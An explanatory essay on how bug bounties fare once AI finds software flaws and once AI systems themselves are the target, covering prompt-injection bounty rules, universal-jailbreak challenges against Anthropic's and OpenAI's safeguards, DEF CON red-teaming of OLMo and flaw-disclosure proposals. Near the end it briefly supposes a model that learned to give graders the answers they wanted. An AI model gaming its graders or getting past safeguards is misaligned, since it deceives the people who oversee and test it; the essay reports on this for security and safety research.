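Filippo Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer who once led the security team for Google's Go programming language, goes further than the other critics. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) first explains why maintainers have always treated security reports as a special obligation. A researcher offered a scarce insight and kept it confidential until the maintainers had a fix, and in return the maintainers owed the researcher a quick response and public credit.

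Valsorda argues that AI has removed both sides of that bargain. Language models are as good as almost any researcher, and maintainers can run them as easily as outsiders can. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and strangers can't help much with that because maintainers have no reason to trust their judgment. Confidentiality matters less because attackers can ask their own models. A few days earlier he had been arguing that curl's July pause went too far, but by the time he finished the essay he could no longer defend answering reports as the best use of a maintainer's time.

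Curl later provided a small test of Valsorda's claim that a model's output is about as noisy as an inbox. Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects sent curl 45 findings, and by 14 November Stenberg considered five of them, or 11%, confirmed vulnerabilities. The rate for outside reporters in the spring was 15–16%. These results are roughly what Valsorda would predict, though the numbers are small and months apart, and almost all the scanner's other findings were ordinary bugs worth knowing about.

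Finding a software flaw now takes less skill than it used to. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Greg Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes looking for one with two free AI models. He followed a model's suggestion to look at add-ons for the website software WordPress and chose a file manager with more than 40,000 installations. Six hours later he had a report of a real flaw that could let an attacker trick an administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. A third party validated it within a day. Otto had deliberately avoided heavily examined software, so his success is weak evidence about hard targets, but it suggests that a shop could find many routine flaws itself before paying anyone to report them.

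Confidentiality has probably kept more of its value than Valsorda allows. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) collects estimates of how often someone independently finds a flaw that another person already knows about. Estimates from the 2017 studies he cites range from about 6% to 22% a year. Spread evenly, 22% a year is about 2% a month. Ellis argues that AI is pushing the rate up. But even if it reached 90% a year, the monthly chance would be about 17%, and a maintainer who fixed the flaw within a month would usually do so before anyone else found it.

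That calculation assumes nobody gets a hint about the flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer who found that his AI agents could work out an exploit once he knew roughly what the flaw was about. Because a single rumour can be enough to reveal the exploit, it is much harder to keep secret while several companies coordinate a fix.

Ellis rejects the idea that AI replaces researchers. "It still takes a crowd," he writes in *Dichotomies* (Ellis, 2026), though he expects AI to play a key role in security without being complete. His better argument is that attackers also exploit misconfigured systems, misplaced passwords and trust between systems, which he considers easier to attack than memory errors in code and harder to fix at scale. Valsorda writes about open-source projects, where anyone can give a model the whole program. But reading a shop's source code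 won't reveal a server that the shop has forgotten it owns, although an AI agent can search for forgotten servers too.

Sprague adds that people who rely on the same few models share blind spots. She argues that running one model a hundred times gives variations on one approach, while thousands of researchers bring different ones. In Zorz's interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), her examples are a refund process that can be abused and an approval step that can be skipped. Finding those requires knowing how the business is supposed to work. She wouldn't say how long people will keep that advantage.

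Suppose a model has a 60% chance of finding the flaw on the shop's login page and a varied crowd has a 40% chance. If their methods are independent, using both gives a 76% chance. The crowd adds 40 percentage points without the model and 16 with it, so the crowd is still useful but worth less to the shop. If most of the crowd uses the same model, the crowd adds almost nothing.

Sprague argues that demand for people is rising. She cites the more than $47 million that researchers earned through HackerOne's bounty platform in the first half of 2026, up more than 25% on the year before. But that total doesn't separate rewards for flaws that models found from rewards for flaws that people found. She acknowledges that routine findings now pay less and that the gains are uneven.

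Both companies have a stake in the answer, since Sprague runs a business that sells access to a crowd and Ellis founded one. Bugcrowd has also reduced its reliance on the crowd by buying Mayhem Security, a maker of automated testing software, in November 2025. It now sells automated testing alongside its researchers' work.

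## How much of the model carries over to flaws in AI systems?

In a 2024 interview with The Stack, *AI rise means bugs are a question of security and safety*, Ellis described AI as a tool that makes hackers on both sides more effective, a target for testing, and a threat when companies rush it into existing systems without thinking through the consequences. The machine-written reports that swamped curl came from people using AI as a tool. When AI is the target, researchers look for AI flaws, which are unsafe, insecure or harmful behaviours of an AI system, whether or not they are conventional vulnerabilities.

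The boundary between AI as a target and AI as a threat is unclear even at Ellis's company. He told The Stack that testing a model for bias treats AI as a target, but a Bugcrowd guide lists bias under AI as a threat and says such issues belong more to AI safety. Ellis thinks safety and security are converging anyway, since the main reason for security is to keep users safe.

Ellis told The Stack that Bugcrowd had been working with OpenAI since about two months before ChatGPT came out, which would be the autumn of 2022, and he also named Anthropic, Google and Amazon. He said on Open Source Security that he had worked with leading AI labs since late 2022 on the security of their systems and on the use of AI in attacks. Ellis is the only source for the details of this work.

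Ellis makes the same case for using a crowd on AI as he does for other software. He repeated it in Computer Weekly's *LLM series*, adding that AI's somewhat autonomous behaviour makes a broad pool of defenders even more useful. In October 2026 he wrote that AI's three roles called for more speed and urgency but no change in fundamentals. However, some of the fundamentals of a bounty program do change when the target is a chatbot.

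### A login flaw and a chatbot

Suppose the invented shop adds a chatbot that answers questions about its products. It usually gives sensible answers about cleaning products, but in one conversation out of 50 it tells the customer that it is safe to mix two that give off a poisonous gas when combined.

Anyone who sends the altered login request gets in every time, but the chatbot gives the dangerous answer only about 2% of the time. A Bugcrowd engineer who asks it the same question ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. If 10,000 customers ask that question, about 200 of them will get the dangerous answer.

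In a prompt injection attack, an outsider's text hijacks an AI agent acting for someone else. Under the rules OpenAI (2026) published for its safety bounty in March 2026, such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold makes triage quick, because an attack that works half the time would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. But it would also exclude the shop's chatbot, which fails far less often but still endangers hundreds of people.

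It is also harder to say what counts as a flaw in an AI system. If strangers can sign in to the shop as other customers, that is clearly a flaw, even if no document says so. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes two incidents, neither involving an attack, in which lawyers filed court briefs containing cases that a language model had made up. If the developer has said that the model sometimes invents cases, it is unclear whether an invented case is a flaw or just part of the known failure rate. McGregor and colleagues conclude that a developer has to publish what a model is for and how well it should perform before anyone can show that it falls short.

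Some answers are harmful only in context. A question about poisonous gas may come from a worried parent or from someone who means to make it, and the wording may be identical. This also makes severity hard to judge. Bugcrowd has added language-model flaws to its severity ratings, and Ellis told ITPro that this would make reporting more transparent (*Inside Bugcrowd's plans to “demystify” AI security with new vulnerability reporting scheme*). A shared list helps researchers and customers use the same terms, but a company can't use it to predict how many people will follow bad advice.

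The shop's developers can find the faulty line in the login code, change it and test the change, but no single line in a model produces the bad advice. The shop could add an instruction or a filter, or the model's developer could retrain it, but any of these may fail when a customer words the question differently. Checking the repair is also slow, because even if the repair had no effect, 50 test conversations would all be free of the bad advice about 36% of the time.

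OpenAI excluded model safety issues from the bug bounty it opened on Bugcrowd in April 2023. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the program page said that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and sent them to a separate form. That is true of many AI flaws but not all. At the exercise McGregor and colleagues describe, a filter meant to block harmful requests only prompted the model again with an instruction to refuse. The organisers could have fixed this by replacing the second prompt with a guaranteed refusal.

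The last difference is how far a flaw spreads. The login flaw affects only one shop. Ruth Appel, who helped develop a proposal for reporting AI flaws, explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that a flaw in one AI system can also appear in others with similar training data or designs. Conventional software can share flaws too, since many companies ship the same components, such as curl. But curl's maintainers can write one fix for everyone, while each AI developer probably has to repair its own model.

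### Standard reports, legal protection and a clearing house

The proposal Appel worked on is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper led by Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT. Ellis wrote on Bugcrowd's website that he co-wrote it with 33 others from machine learning, law, security and policy. The paper makes three proposals.

The paper proposes a standard flaw report that lists the system, the time, the behaviour and the steps to reproduce it. Ellis compares this to the disclose.io templates, which standardised disclosure policies.

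The 2025 paper also asks AI companies for a safe harbor. The Federation of American Scientists notes that leading companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, and that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection. A full safe harbor for conventional software already has to include an exemption from terms of service. The paper adds protection from account bans, because a researcher without an account can't test the model.

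This promise is harder for an AI company to make than for the shop. A researcher can prove the login flaw on a test account and stop there. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon sends the same messages as somebody who wants the weapon, and if the test succeeds, the researcher has the instructions. The company would need a way to tell them apart, such as advance registration, but requiring registration would exclude customers who find a flaw by accident.

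The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every developer it affects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how reports could be tagged so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to those about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to those about cybersecurity. Ellis called the centre "a brilliant idea". Its weakness is that a report sent to a dozen competing companies may not stay private for long.

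Ellis has a commercial interest in some of this. His article also recommends bounties for AI flaws and dedicated reporting interfaces, and offers Bugcrowd as an example of both. Bugcrowd's competitor HackerOne also backed the paper, in Cohen and Sherrets's *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. However, most of the authors Ellis describes come from outside the bounty business, and a free public clearing house could take work away from the platforms.

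Progress since then has been uneven. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of vendors didn't mention AI in their policies, and that another 39% turned away reports about AI or had no reporting channel. Vendors focused on technical vulnerabilities, but most real incidents involved content that AI systems produced.

Standard reports have advanced furthest. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers also found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. They then built a tool with six required questions that can send one report to many developers, security agencies and databases. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it.

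Some image generators can produce child sexual abuse material, and a researcher who keeps or submits the output as evidence may be committing a crime, a problem that doesn't arise with a login flaw. The tool's form also checks for this at the start and directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

Longpre and colleagues still consider AI flaw reporting "decades behind" software flaw reporting. They tried the form with security researchers who had found real flaws, but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. A common form also doesn't reduce the legal risk, which only the companies or the law can remove.

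### What AI bounties have paid for

The model works well when an AI company uses it as an ordinary software company would, as OpenAI's 2023 bounty shows. OpenAI (2023) offered between $200 and $20,000 for vulnerabilities in its products, and Bugcrowd managed the program. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, which is about 12 a month. These were security vulnerabilities, so the total isn't evidence that a crowd can find cases where an AI system gives dangerous advice.

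The safety bounty that OpenAI added in 2026, also on Bugcrowd, accepts some AI flaws that aren't conventional vulnerabilities. It covers agents that leak a user's data after reading a malicious web page, but not jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its safety rules. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The 2023 objection therefore still applies as a condition of payment, which the shop's chatbot would probably not meet.

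Two programs in 2024 tried paying for reports of AI behaviour under much looser rules. In one, Bugcrowd and the software firm ConductorAI oversaw the US Defense Department's bias bounty, which ran from 29 January to 27 February. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported $24,000 in prizes for examples of a language model treating legally protected groups unfairly. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings then competed for the money.

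The winner, who signs as Keith, described the contest in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. He submitted 150 findings. The organisers had no list of bias types to score them against and no clear test for bias. They dismissed some of his reports because the model had hedged with words such as "may" or "likely". Other reports passed Bugcrowd's checks, but the client then decided that the output wasn't biased. Several lost their accepted status after he asked for a higher rating.

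One of Keith's proofs shows why the judges had a difficult job. He got the model to choose the same three people out of five ten times in a row, and pointed out that this would almost never happen at random. But a model may repeat itself for reasons unrelated to bias, including good ones. The stronger test is to change only the candidates' sex or ethnicity and see whether the choice changes. A bounty hunter who finds a login flaw doesn't have to design a controlled experiment like this to get paid. Keith says he moved towards such experiments as the contest went on.

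McGregor and colleagues ran into the same difficulty at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, in August 2024. Over two days, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports through software that included Bugcrowd's. The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available, an average of about $15 per participant. One security engineer earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid.

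Most reports were sent back at the first stage of review, usually because the hacker had shown one bad answer and the judges wanted evidence that the model failed systematically. The judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting single examples and kept $500 for systematic failures. Hackers could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. But the engineer, who would have given up without the small payments, went on to win several of the larger rewards.

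The organisers also recorded every prompt and answer, so the judges could see the answers that participants didn't submit. This matters a great deal for AI flaws, because someone who asks a question 100 times and submits only the two bad answers can make a rare failure look like a constant one.

The results give mixed support to Ellis's argument that a crowd brings variety. Most participants attacked the safety filter, though the model's documentation made many other claims they could have tested. One participant with a background in policy research examined a use that the documentation implied. More hackers would probably have produced more jailbreaks, but a few doctors or teachers might have tried something else.

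Anthropic avoided much of the argument over what counts as a flaw by setting a fixed test. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty in which participants received ten questions that a protected version of Claude should refuse to answer. They succeeded only if they got detailed answers to all ten, which Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying.

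A public challenge followed, with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and the other two needed several jailbreaks.

These results add to Anthropic's own measurements. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that the safeguards cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 89% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a universal jailbreak is much harder than a single one, so an average can't show how well the safeguards hold up against persistent attackers. Paying people to keep attacking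 the safeguards is a reasonable way to find out.

OpenAI used a similar design in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get past the model's safeguards on five biology questions. Researchers had to apply to take part.

A fixed test solves several of the chatbot's problems. Everyone knows what counts, the judges can check an entry, and a universal jailbreak is a systematic failure by definition. But researchers find only what the company already feared, and nobody at the shop would have put cleaning products on the list. The looser contests left room for unexpected findings, but the judges spent their time arguing about whether those findings were flaws.

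### What outsiders can't see

Most outside researchers can only type to a model and read its answers, and some flaws rarely or never appear in those answers. For example, a model might have learned during training to give the answers its graders wanted, and the evidence would be in the training records. A company may also use a model internally for months before the public can test it.

Some failures are too rare for a contest to find reliably. If a model did something dangerous once in a million ordinary conversations, 300,000 conversations would have about a 26% chance of showing it. Bounty hunters search for failures deliberately, which improves their chances if they know what to look for. The AI company can search its records of far more conversations than any contest will produce.

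Bounties can cover some unreleased systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"* reported that participants would get early access to Anthropic's safeguards, with rewards of up to $15,000. But programs that give wider access tend to admit fewer participants. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the next round was invite-only so that staff could answer submissions promptly.

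In late 2026 both companies gave a few outside evaluators much deeper access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

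Six people with access to internal records can investigate things that 495 people at a conference can't. They could compare what a company says about a model with what its staff have seen, or examine a model before anyone decides to release it. Adding more outsiders barely helps with flaws that take inside access to find, because each outsider has almost no chance of finding them.

The reply is that outsiders and in-house teams find different flaws. Longpre told Stanford HAI that many AI flaws appear only once millions of people use a model, and that in-house teams and approved contractors had missed much of what goes wrong. Evaluators inside the laboratory are unlikely to ask about the shop's cleaning products, or to notice bad legal advice in a language none of them speaks. A chemist or a lawyer using the chatbot might notice such flaws at once, but would need somewhere to report them.

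OpenAI's 2023 bounty barred researchers from publishing the vulnerabilities they submitted, a rule that Katie Moussouris told TechTarget was "shortsighted". An embedded evaluator may be able to tell the public more than a bounty hunter working under that rule, even if OpenAI can redact the evaluator's report.
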